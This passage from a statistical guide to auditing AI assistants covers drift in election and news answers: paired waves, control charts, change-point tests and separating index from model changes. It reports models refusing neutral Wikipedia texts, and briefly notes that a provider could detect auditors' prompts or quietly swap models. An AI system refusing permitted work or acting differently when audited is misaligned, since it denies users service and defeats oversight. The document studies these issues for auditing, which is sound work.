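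If a round of questions lasts ten days and the provider updates the model on the fifth, about half the answers come from each version. The auditor should send the questions in random order, so that an update doesn't affect the answers on only one topic, and record the time of each answer, not just the date the round finished.

### A fixed core and a rotating remainder

An auditor should keep most questions word for word, because new wording alone can change an answer. Cen and colleagues kept their questions about Joe Biden after he left the presidential race in July 2024, and added the same questions about Kamala Harris. Dai and colleagues, who ask models to repeat Wikipedia articles, saved one version of each article so that later edits could not affect the results.

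A fixed list of questions goes out of date, and a company can fix its answers to those questions alone. The auditor can deal with both problems by rotating some of the questions. In a set of 100, for example, 70 could be permanent and 30 could rotate, with ten replaced in each wave. Each rotating question then stays for three waves, and any two consecutive waves share 90 questions. A question asked in only one wave could reveal a new error but wouldn't help measure change.

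A fixed list can also mislead if too many of its questions have the same correct answer. The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in July 2023. The paper compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy in recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

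Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* They pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version was working out the answer, so GPT-4's usual guess had changed, but it had not lost an ability. The June version's programs often failed because it put formatting marks around its code, and the test tried to run the marks as well. After Chen, Zaharia and Zou added numbers that were not prime, the drop in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%.

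Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what a model can do and what it does when asked matters less for audits of public information, because a voter who reads the wrong deadline is misled even if the model could have found the right one. The flaw in the test, that its questions all had the same correct answer, matters a great deal. If an auditor asks "Can I register on election day?" only in states where the answer is yes, an assistant that switches from always saying yes to always saying no will seem to have become much less accurate. The question set should also include states where the answer is no.

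### Comparing the same questions in pairs

When both waves use the same questions, the auditor can compare each answer with the earlier answer to the same question. This cancels out the difficulty of the questions. The standard error of the change is then √(2*W*/(*QK*)), where *W* is the average within-question variance, *Q* the number of questions and *K* the number of answers to each.

The invented audit from the section on repeats had 100 questions, an error rate of 15% and a *W* of 0.025. Here is the standard error of a change between two of its waves, in percentage points:

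| Questions in the second wave | One answer each | Ten answers each |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| A new 100 from the same pool | 5.0 | 4.6 |

An auditor who asks the same questions each time has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about six points with one answer per question, or two points with ten answers per question. If the questions are new each time, the auditor couldn't distinguish changes of that size from differences between the question lists, even with ten answers per question.

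An auditor who has one answer per question from each round can count the questions whose answers switched between right and wrong. Suppose that out of 100 questions, seven went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right, which raises the error rate by six points. If nothing had changed, each switch would have been equally likely to go either way. Eight coin tosses split at least as unevenly as seven to one about 7% of the time, so this result suggests a change but isn't convincing evidence of one.

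Pairing also protects the audit against missing answers. Some of AI Watchman's waves were incomplete, and the counts that Dai and colleagues publish show how this can distort a rate:

| System | Wave in 2025 | Items tested | Refused or flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28 July | 3,774 | 90 | 2.38% |
| | 4 August | 2,895 | 62 | 2.14% |
| | 11 August | 3,774 | 89 | 2.36% |
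| DeepSeek, in English | 14 August | 3,774 | 96 | 2.54% |
| | 29 August | 1,480 | 69 | 4.66% |

The moderation service gave almost exactly the same results in every complete wave, so its dip on 4 August must come from the missing items. DeepSeek's refusal rate seems nearly to double in two weeks, even though it refused only 69 items in the incomplete wave, compared with 94 to 98 in each of five complete waves. The simplest explanation is that it would have repeated most of the missing items without objection. Comparing only the 1,480 items that both waves contain would show whether DeepSeek's answers had changed.

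### Did the BBC's two rounds show an improvement?

The largest repeated audit of news answers could not use pairs. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The broadcasters asked 30 shared questions in 14 languages, and some of them added questions about local news. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to the EBU.

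Of the 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. The most common was poor sourcing (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing.

An auditor can't tell from the 45% whether the assistants were improving, because only the BBC had done an earlier round, in December 2024. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 14-point fall would be about 6 to 22 points. But four assistants answered each question and probably struggled with the same ones, so the interval should be wider. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question, it would be about 3 to 25 points,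 so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

The design is a more serious rival to real improvement, because the audit changed between rounds:

| | December 2024 | May and June 2025 | Probable effect on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro, Perplexity Pro, standard Gemini | Free versions of all four | Unclear, perhaps higher |
| Questions | Chosen closer to the test | Chosen further ahead, with probably fewer fast-moving stories | Lower |

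The EBU also mentions small differences in method and in how it defined the main figures. The change in questions could matter most. In the second round, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If assistants failed on 60% of fast-moving stories and 30% of slower ones, reducing fast-moving stories from half the questions to a quarter would lower the overall failure rate from 45% to 37.5% without any improvement in the assistants.

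Some of the detailed results are more convincing than the total. The number of answers with no direct link to a source fell from 25 in the first round to one in the second. Counting links takes little judgement, and the mix of stories probably has little effect on the count. The fall in inaccurate answers, from 31% to 25%, is small enough that it could be due to chance.

News audits will always have this difficulty, since nobody could ask about the Myanmar earthquake before it happened. But an auditor could match questions by type, for example by asking in every round about the death toll of a disaster two months earlier. The auditor could also repeat a few questions that never go out of date, such as "Who is the Pope?", to get some true pairs. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still quoting the October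 2025 figures in July 2026, so there seems to have been no newer round by then.

### Control charts and change-points

After many waves, comparing each one with the last becomes a poor method. A slow decline may never produce a large difference between neighbours, and an auditor who runs a significance test every week will sooner or later get a false alarm. The physicist Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to deal with the same problem in factories. For an audit it works like this:

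1. Collect about 20 waves during which nothing is known to have changed, and average their error rates. This is the centre line.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of those waves, which measures how far a typical wave falls from the centre line.
3. Draw one limit three standard deviations above the centre line and another three below it.
4. Plot each new wave, and treat any point outside the limits as an alarm.
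5. Ask the questions again before reporting a change. If it is real, start a new centre line.

In the invented audit, waves with ten answers to each question would have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the limits would be 13.5% and 16.5%. With one answer to each question, the standard deviation would be 1.6 points and the limits about 10.3% and 19.7%. These figures include only the variation between repeats. Real waves also differ because they are run on different days, so the auditor should measure the spread of actual waves instead of relying on the formula.

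If the results vary only by chance, a point falls outside the limits about once in 370 waves. Limits wide enough to make false alarms this rare can also delay the detection of small changes. If the error rate rises from 15% to 17%, the chart with ten answers each has an 84% chance of raising an alarm at the next wave. The chart with one answer each would need 24 waves on average, or more than five months of weekly testing.

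A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small changes sooner than a control chart because it adds up evidence from successive waves. To look for a rise of two percentage points, the auditor takes each wave's error rate, subtracts the centre line and one more point, and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. With a centre line of 15%, waves of 17%, 18% and 16% would bring the total to 1, 3 and 3. A second total does the same for falls. With single answers and an alarm at a total of 6.3, the invented audit would detect the rise after about seven waves instead of the control chart's 24, with slightly fewer false alarms.

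Both methods are meant to detect a change as it happens. Change-point detection uses stored waves to estimate when a past change happened. Suppose eight waves had error rates of 14%, 16%, 15%, 15%, 19%, 18%, 20% and 19%. The auditor tries every place to split the series in two, calculates the average error rate on each side, and adds up the squared differences between each wave's rate and the average for its side. With no split, the total is 36. Splitting after the fourth wave reduces it to 4, while splitting one wave earlier or later reduces it only to 16.8, so the change probably came between the fourth and fifth waves.

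Even a series of pure noise has a best place to divide it, so the auditor shuffles the eight rates many times and finds the best division each time. Only about 3% of shuffles would produce a division as clear as the one in the real order. This check assumes that neighbouring waves are no more alike than distant ones, so it can give false confidence when the assistant's sources drift gradually, as Gemini's did in Sielinski's nine-day study.

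### Three steps in the autumn of 2024

Cen and colleagues looked for changes in thousands of open-ended answers that nobody could grade by hand. A program converted each answer into 384 numbers, chosen so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same question over the whole period. They also divided the questions by whether events should affect the answer. For example, the answer to "When is the 2024 US presidential election?" should be the same in August and October, but the answer to a question about who will win may change.

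Among six models without web access, the plots show sudden, lasting changes on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October 2024. The researchers could explain only the last one. It appeared only in GPT-4o's answers, and OpenAI had moved the name "gpt-4o" to a newer version of the model at that time.

The step on 3 September appeared in several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, though not in Google's. Cen and colleagues conclude that something other than the news must have changed, since these models had no access to it. A change in the researchers' own software would explain the step better than model updates would, because two competitors are unlikely to update several models on the same day, and at least two of the Claude models were dated versions. The researchers noted that they began using a different Perplexity model on 3 September, so somebody may have edited the program that day.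 An auditor can check for this by logging every change to the audit's code and by sending the same questions to a downloaded model, which cannot change. If that model's answers also shift, the audit itself caused the shift.

An apparent change can also come from the design of the audit. To save money, Cen and colleagues cut off every answer after 128 tokens, about 100 words. The results for GPT-4o with web search shifted abruptly in mid-October, when the number of unfinished answers rose, and the researchers think the cut-off may be responsible. An auditor who plots answer length and the share of unfinished answers beside the error rate would notice such a problem quickly.

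A sudden change in answers can also be statistically clear but trivial for users. Before 3 September, a typical reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a question about vote shares began with an explanation that accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, it began with an apology, but the content was much the same. Measuring the distance between texts is a good way to choose which answers a person should read, but it can't show whether the answers have become better or worse.

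### Watching hundreds of topics at once

AI Watchman covers 421 social issues in 52 categories, from gun policy to the Cultural Revolution. Dai and colleagues ask GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia texts about each issue and count how often the models refuse. Because the texts are neutral and public, the researchers expect few refusals. On average, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the texts and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, while DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4%.

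The count includes only explicit refusals, and GPT-5 more often offers a summary or leaves out passages instead, so its lower figure does not mean that it withholds only a third as much as GPT-4.1. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5. On 15 August 2025, they also began to shorten a text and try again if a model objected to its length, so comparisons across that date partly measure the change in procedure.

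A system that tracks 421 topics will raise false alarms even when nothing has changed. Testing each topic at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 21 false alarms per model in every wave. A control chart for each topic, with limits at three standard deviations, would still produce about 30 per model a year if the waves were fortnightly.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of topics, 421, which gives about 0.012%. A milder one, from the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms. The auditor ranks the topics from the smallest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least as large) to the largest. The auditor then finds the last topic whose p-value is no more than 5% times its rank divided by 421, and concludes that answers changed on that topic and all those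 ranked before it.

Neither remedy suits topics with about ten texts and one answer to each, as in AI Watchman. Even if a model switched from repeating all ten texts to refusing all ten, the coin-toss test would give a probability of 0.2%, well above the strict threshold. The waves are therefore best for screening. To confirm a change, the auditor needs to run the suspicious texts many more times, along with some others for comparison.

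### Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for texts about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to pressure over the war in Gaza, but they acknowledge that random variation or another system update could explain the rise.

The data offer little support for the political explanation. With about ten texts in the topic, the rise probably means that GPT-4.1 refused six texts instead of two. It gave inconsistent results across waves for 173 of the 3,121 texts. If these were spread randomly across topics of ten texts, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one topic contained four or more of them. The first wave included only 2,650 of 3,774 items, so the 20% may be based on fewer than ten texts. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, which has no obvious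 connection with Gaza. Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation service became stricter about Israel, although OpenAI would have had at least as much reason to adjust GPT-5, its newest model, released in early August.

The evidence of a change is stronger for abortion. In the wave of 2 September, GPT-5 refused 20% of the texts in this category, up from none, but this was only two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose to 30%, or three articles.

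Dai and colleagues then did what most monitoring projects cannot afford and sent four of the texts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Article | Result in the regular waves | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (unrelated) | Not refused | 0 |

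A single answer can be unreliable: GPT-4.1 refuses the article on anti-abortion movements three times out of four, yet the regular wave recorded no refusal. The results for the article "Abortion" support a real change. If its refusal rate had been 88% all along, the chance of seeing no refusal in either of the earlier complete waves would have been only about 1.4%. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals of abortion texts probably did increase, but some doubt remains because all the repeats came after the rise. An auditor who collects 20 repeats of the most important questions at the start of an audit will have a baseline for such comparisons.

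The repeats don't show what caused the change. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators were debating a bill against sending abortion pills by post, which passed on 3 September, but they call the link speculation. GPT-5's refusals rose in a wave that finished the day before the bill passed, so its passage cannot have caused the rise, although the debate could have. But abortion is in the US news so often that a rise in almost any week would have been close to a political event. The reasons GPT-5 gave were medical, such as "detailed medical instructions or dosages", but a model's explanation is poor evidence of why it refused.

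## Did the index, the model or the world change?

When an assistant starts to make more errors, the cause may be a change in the facts, a web page, the search system or the model. An auditor outside the company can rarely identify the exact cause, but can often tell whether the assistant is retrieving different material or the model is answering differently. The auditor can only do this if the necessary records and comparison runs were in place before the change.

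The cause of a change affects who can fix the errors. An election office can correct its own web page, but only the company can change the model.

### Causes and the traces they leave

| What changed | Trace | Effect on answers with search off |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | A new entry in the answer key | The answers stay the same, but correct ones become outdated |
| The text of a page | The same address with different text | None |
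| The pages in the index | An address appears for the first time, or stops appearing even when a search names it | None |
| The ranking | The same search queries bring up different pages, or the same pages in a different order | None |
| The model's search queries | Different wording in the log, or no search at all | None, unless the model has changed too |
| The model | Different answers from the same question and the same documents | The answers can change |
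| The hidden instructions | Often a change in tone, length or refusals | The answers can change if the instructions also apply without search |

The cause of a wrong or changed answer is often hard to tell from the answer alone. In September 2025, when the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death was a trending search, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues asked GPT-4o about it for *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025). The model, which could choose whether to search the web, lacked recent information and wrongly reported that Hatton was alive. An auditor who saw only this answer might blame an out-of-date page, but a log would show whether the model had searched at all.

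Answers can also change for technical reasons that don't appear in the table. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions different chips, different software and requests sent to misconfigured servers. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected the bugs, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The same year, the chatbot Grok answered users on X with altered hidden instructions on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

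### Five controls

1. Log every search query and every address, in order. The log should include pages the assistant consulted but did not cite, if the API returns them. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes an analysis of about 14,000 conversations that found a substantial gap between the pages models seemed to visit and those they cited. An auditor can't fill in missing records later by running the same queries on Google. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that the assistants' own searches almost never returned the pages that Google or Bing did, and this was true even of Google's Gemini.

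2. Save a copy of every cited page on the day of the answer, and calculate its checksum. The next part of this section explains how.

3. Ask the same questions with search off, at the same time as the main wave. These answers depend on what the model learned in training, so a change in the index can't affect them.

4. Use a dated snapshot of the model for both runs. If the error rate with search off changes by more than the noise floor, the auditor should check the answer key and the grading first.

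5. Give the model the same saved documents in every wave. The auditor stores the text of the pages retrieved in the first wave, then puts it into the prompt with the question and turns search off. If the answers change, the index can't be responsible. The documents should stay in the same order, because Chen and Koudas found in controlled experiments that reordering the sources changes a model's choices.

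The saved-documents run is better for detecting changes than for measuring the true error rate, because an assistant may give its model only extracts from a page, and the auditor usually can't see which ones.

### Checking whether a page has changed

A checksum is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always produces the same code, and changing even a comma almost certainly produces a different one, so the auditor can compare thousands of pages between waves without rereading them. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code whatever the length of the page.

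Sielinski used checksums in the nine-day study of citations to test whether page edits could explain why the assistants kept citing different websites. A program saved the cited pages during each collection, extracted the readable text and calculated its SHA-256 checksum. For most of the leading websites, the text stayed the same from day to day while their shares of citations rose and fell. Edits therefore can't explain most of the variation.

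Some checksums changed every day, including those for Runner's World on Perplexity. Sielinski suspects that the cause was advertisements, timestamps and similar elements that differ each time a page loads. If so, the program missed some of this material, which it was supposed to remove before calculating the checksum. An auditor of deadlines can avoid many false alarms by also storing the sentence that contains the date and checking whether it has changed.

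An unchanged checksum rules out an edit to that page, but not a change elsewhere on the web, such as a new page displacing it. Some websites also block the programs that save pages, and Sielinski's program could not process PDFs or videos, which election offices may well use.

The assistant may also have used an older version of the page than the saved copy, because the index may not have been updated. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how long new pages take to reach AI answers. They published posts about a concept they had invented, so no older page could account for a citation. Eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within a week, after delays of 24 hours to more than five days. An auditor should therefore wait at least a week before concluding that a correction has had no effect.

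### A rise from 5% to 20%

Suppose an auditor asks 200 questions about voting in September and again in October, using one fixed snapshot through an API. These are the invented results:

| | September errors | October errors | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) | 33 | 3 |
| Search off | 16 (8%) | 16 (8%) | 4 | 4 |

The error rate rose by 15 percentage points with search on and did not change with search off, so something connected with search probably caused the rise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two changes is about 9 to 21 points, if the answers in the two runs vary independently.

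An out-of-date answer key could produce the same pattern, so it is too early to blame the index. If several states changed their rules in late September and the auditor missed it, the assistant could find the new rules through search and be marked wrong for correct answers. With search off, it would still give the old rules, and the auditor would still mark them correct. The auditor should first check the 33 newly wrong answers against official sources.

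If the answer key is right, the pages, the index, the ranking or the search queries may have changed. The company may also have changed the instructions that govern the search tool, which would not affect the run without search. It is less likely that the model snapshot itself now handles retrieved pages differently.

The auditor can test that last possibility with the saved documents. In October, the auditor gives the snapshot the September documents and gets an error rate of 5%, then gives it the October documents and gets 19%. The model is still as accurate on the old documents as it was, so the new documents are enough to explain nearly all of the rise.

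In the log, the queries look much the same in both months, but 27 of the 33 newly wrong answers cite a commercial voter guide that no September answer cited. The guide lists deadlines from the previous election. The official pages have the same checksums as before, yet the assistant has stopped citing many of them.

If the guide went online in October, the obvious explanation is that the index now includes it. If it has been online since spring, the auditor can't tell whether the company only just added it to the index or whether it was there all along and rose in the ranking.

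Now suppose that the company releases a new snapshot in November while the old one is still available. The auditor can test both snapshots on both sets of documents:

| Error rate | September documents | October documents |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 5% | 19% |
| New snapshot | 6% | 11% |

The new model is no more accurate with good sources, but it makes fewer errors when the search results include the outdated guide. If users move to it, the error rate they see could fall from about 20% to about 11%, even with the guide still in the results. An auditor who hadn't made this comparison might think the company had fixed its index.

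### How quickly do sources change?

A change in sources is weak evidence that the answers have changed, because sources change often. Kirsten and colleagues sent queries about politics, science, shopping and general knowledge to Google's ordinary search and several AI search systems in July and August 2025. They repeated the queries in September, about two months later. The Jaccard overlap between the links from the two rounds was 45% for ordinary search results but only 18% for AI Overviews. Gemini was an exception among the AI systems, with sources nearly as consistent as those of ordinary search.

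The topics in the answers changed much less. For each query, a language model listed the concepts that appeared in any system's results, and the researchers calculated what share of them each system covered. These shares barely changed between rounds. This suggests that the answers stayed about as broad, but it doesn't show whether they were accurate, because an answer with an outdated deadline covers the same concepts as one with the right deadline.

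The 18% also overstates how much AI Overviews changed in two months. Kirsten and colleagues collected one answer per query in each round, so they could not separate gradual change from the variation between any two runs. In another test, they asked 209 yes-or-no questions and repeated them five minutes later. Between 11% and 17% of the AI Overviews switched between yes, no and a mixed answer. One correctly stated that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, but five minutes later it stated the opposite. The border had not changed, and the model or index was unlikely to have changed in so short a time. Answers to most questions are probably more stable, because the researchers chose questions on which a language model was nearly undecided.

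Chen and Koudas did separate drift from noise. They sent 651 questions about home internet to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through their APIs every day for 90 days in the summer of 2026. They then divided the period into fortnights and looked at which pages of a website each assistant cited most. Within a single fortnight, 63% to 67% of the variation between pages was repeatable, and the rest was noise. The share that two fortnights had in common fell as the gap between them grew:

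| Gap between fortnights | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks | 14% | 29% | 0% |

Perplexity's figures are less certain, because 96% of its answers cited nothing.

Random differences in the assistants' search queries would affect neighbouring and distant fortnights equally. The steady decline means something else was also changing, such as the pages, the index, the ranking or the kinds of query the models wrote. An auditor who runs a wave every three months should therefore expect many new sources even if the answers are no better or worse.

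### Before and after a fact check

An auditor who knows when a new page appeared can look for its effect on the answers. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before it published its articles on them, and again afterwards. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and sent it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models through their APIs. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

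Full Fact's list contains 33 errors from before it published its fact checks and six from afterwards. Some corrections followed the fact checks closely. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model had treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all three corrected the error. In other cases, Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when debunking a claim, which is the clearest evidence that a new page affected an answer.

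Other errors remained. Two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

The fall from 33 errors to six does not measure the effect of the fact checks. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so readers cannot compare error rates. It also does not describe a comparison with claims it did not fact-check. Other news outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and some wrong answers would have become right by chance. But chance should also have turned some right answers wrong, and the list has no clear example of that. If Full Fact retested the chatbots that had been right at first, chance is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

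For a fairer test, an auditor would pair finished fact checks and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair is published first. The auditor would ask the system about both claims several times before the first article appears and again a week after, while the second is still unpublished. If, over many pairs, answers improved more for the claims whose fact checks were published, the articles would be the likely cause. Old rumours would suit this test better than breaking news, where a week's delay could do harm.

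Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through an API meant for developers. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that Gemini consistently debunked them. But it ran this test after Full Fact contacted it about the results, when the fact checks were presumably already online. The retest therefore can't show how Gemini would have answered on the website before the fact checks were published. OpenAI also objected to the use of the API, and pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves.

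### Testing for a changed model

An auditor can look for an unannounced change to a model by comparing samples of its output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly asked models to continue passages from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the API and ten from a reference. The reference can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date.
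3. Compare pairs of answers character by character and count the positions where they differ.
4. Check whether answers from different samples differ more than answers from the same sample. If both samples come from the same model, they should not.
5. Mix the two samples, divide them at random and repeat the calculation many times. If the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the random ones, the model has probably changed.

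The test applies the idea of a noise floor to the whole text of an answer. In simulations, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change, such as a compressed model or a hidden watermark in the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. The output of 11 services differed from that of the models Meta had published.

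For an AI assistant, the auditor should run this test with search off, because new web pages would otherwise change the text and set off an alarm even if the model hadn't changed.

Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used the probabilities that some APIs return for each possible next token. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months, and compared the average probabilities from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes, but none in OpenAI's 19 services. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied these probabilities.

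Their 2026 method does not use the probabilities. It looks for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model can alter which one is more likely. To find them, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then send each prompt three times a day.

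Three answers to one prompt are too few to show that the model has changed. If it is still evenly split between two first words, all three answers will start with the same word a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is only about one in 1,000. Chauvin and colleagues also required a change to last at least four days. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the company Together AI, which had begun to redirect requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

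An alarm from any of these tests means that the output has changed, not that it has become less accurate. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of a difference in output and the change in accuracy. After an alarm, the auditor should repeat the saved-documents run, which measures the errors that matter to the audit.

A test that raises no alarm is even weaker evidence than one that does. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of models, and warns that passing it does not prove a reseller is supplying the right model. The test covers only the prompts in the sample. A company could also send only some requests to a different model, or recognise an auditor's prompts and treat them differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to counter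 both tactics by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But it needs a reference copy of the model that the auditor can fully access, and outsiders have no such copy of the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

### What an outsider cannot identify

Even when a test clearly detects a change, it may not identify the cause, because a new model, new hidden instructions and new hardware can all change the output in similar ways. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their probability test can't tell these causes apart. When they asked four companies about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, while xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

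Auditors who use an API can query a dated snapshot of the model, which makes a model change a less likely explanation for new answers, but they can't choose a snapshot on a website. If a company updates both its model and its index overnight, someone auditing the website can't tell how many of the new errors each update caused, because nobody outside the company can run the old model with the new index.

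Outsiders also can't see some details of the search system. They can tell that a page has disappeared from the results, but not whether the company removed it from the index or ranked it too low to appear. In the voting example, the auditor can report that the new errors came through search and that most cited the outdated guide. Only the company's records could show when the guide entered the index and why the assistant began using it over other sources.

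## When is an observed error stable, reproducible and representative?

An auditor often has only a screenshot of an error to start from. To establish that the error is stable, reproducible and representative, the auditor has to repeat the question over several days, ask a second team to try it and find out what ordinary users see.

In an invented example, a reader sends a newsroom a screenshot on 2 October of an AI assistant's answer that gives 26 October as the voter registration deadline in the reader's state. The official deadline is 19 October, so anyone who trusts the answer could miss it. The newsroom wants to know what it can truthfully publish.

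### Before the first repeat

The newsroom should first save everything the reader can provide, including the whole conversation, the time, the product and plan, the memory settings and the pages the answer cited. The last reply alone can mislead, because the reader may have mentioned another state earlier in the conversation.

Screenshots can also be fake. When odd AI Overviews spread on social media in May 2024, Google acknowledged in *AI Overviews* that some contained errors, but said people had also shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". A shared link to the conversation is harder to fake. If the reader has no link, the newsroom can still run its tests, because they don't depend on the screenshot being genuine.

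Next, the newsroom checks the answer against official sources for the place and election in question. Full Fact found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer could be correct for a reader in England but wrong for one in Wales.

The newsroom also has to decide what counts as the same error. In Full Fact's trial of chatbots earlier in 2026, three systems misidentified a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station in different ways. Grok described it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, ChatGPT as a fire in a Tel Aviv apartment block in 2024, and a Gemini model as old footage from October 2024. For the registration question, the newsroom decides to count any deadline later than 19 October as the error and to record other mistakes separately.

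Finally, the newsroom writes an analysis plan that fixes the number of repeats, the days and the wordings. Without one, it might keep trying until the error came back. An error that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, so publishing only the attempt that produced it would make a rare error look easy to reproduce.

### Twelve errors in 20 repeats

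The newsroom asks the reader's exact question, which names the state, 20 times on the assistant's website, each time using a new logged-out session and a connection in the reader's state. Twelve of the 20 answers give a deadline that is too late, an error rate of 60%.

Twenty answers are a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval that works well for small samples, is:

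(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.6), *n* is the number of repeats (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The midpoint is 0.584 and the margin is 0.197, so the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The newsroom can report that the error is common, but it can't report that the assistant is wrong more than half the time.

| Errors in 20 repeats | Measured rate | 95% interval |
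|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |

Even if all 20 answers had been correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. At that rate, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Likewise, if all 20 answers were wrong, the true error rate could be as low as about 86%.

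Twenty repeats are more useful for finding an occasional error than for measuring how often it occurs. An error that occurs in 10% of answers has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). For an error that occurs in 1% of answers, the newsroom would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Why the first answer doesn't count

The 12 errors do not include the one in the reader's screenshot. The reader sent the newsroom that answer because it gave the wrong deadline, so the screenshot doesn't show how often the assistant makes that mistake.

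The screenshot can show that the error happened, but it can't help estimate how often it happens. If the assistant gave the wrong date to one person in 10,000, the 20 new repeats would almost certainly contain no errors. Adding the screenshot would make that one error in 21 answers, or almost 5%, which is nearly 500 times the true rate.

Auditors who pick out the most striking errors in their data may overestimate how often those errors recur. Imagine 200 questions that each have a 20% chance of a wrong answer. If an auditor asks each one three times, the assistant will probably get one or two wrong all three times by chance (200 × 0.2³ = 1.6). The auditor might report that the assistant always gets those questions wrong, when its true error rate on them is 20%. To avoid this, the auditor should ask the chosen questions again and use only the new answers.

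### Repeats on one day are not independent

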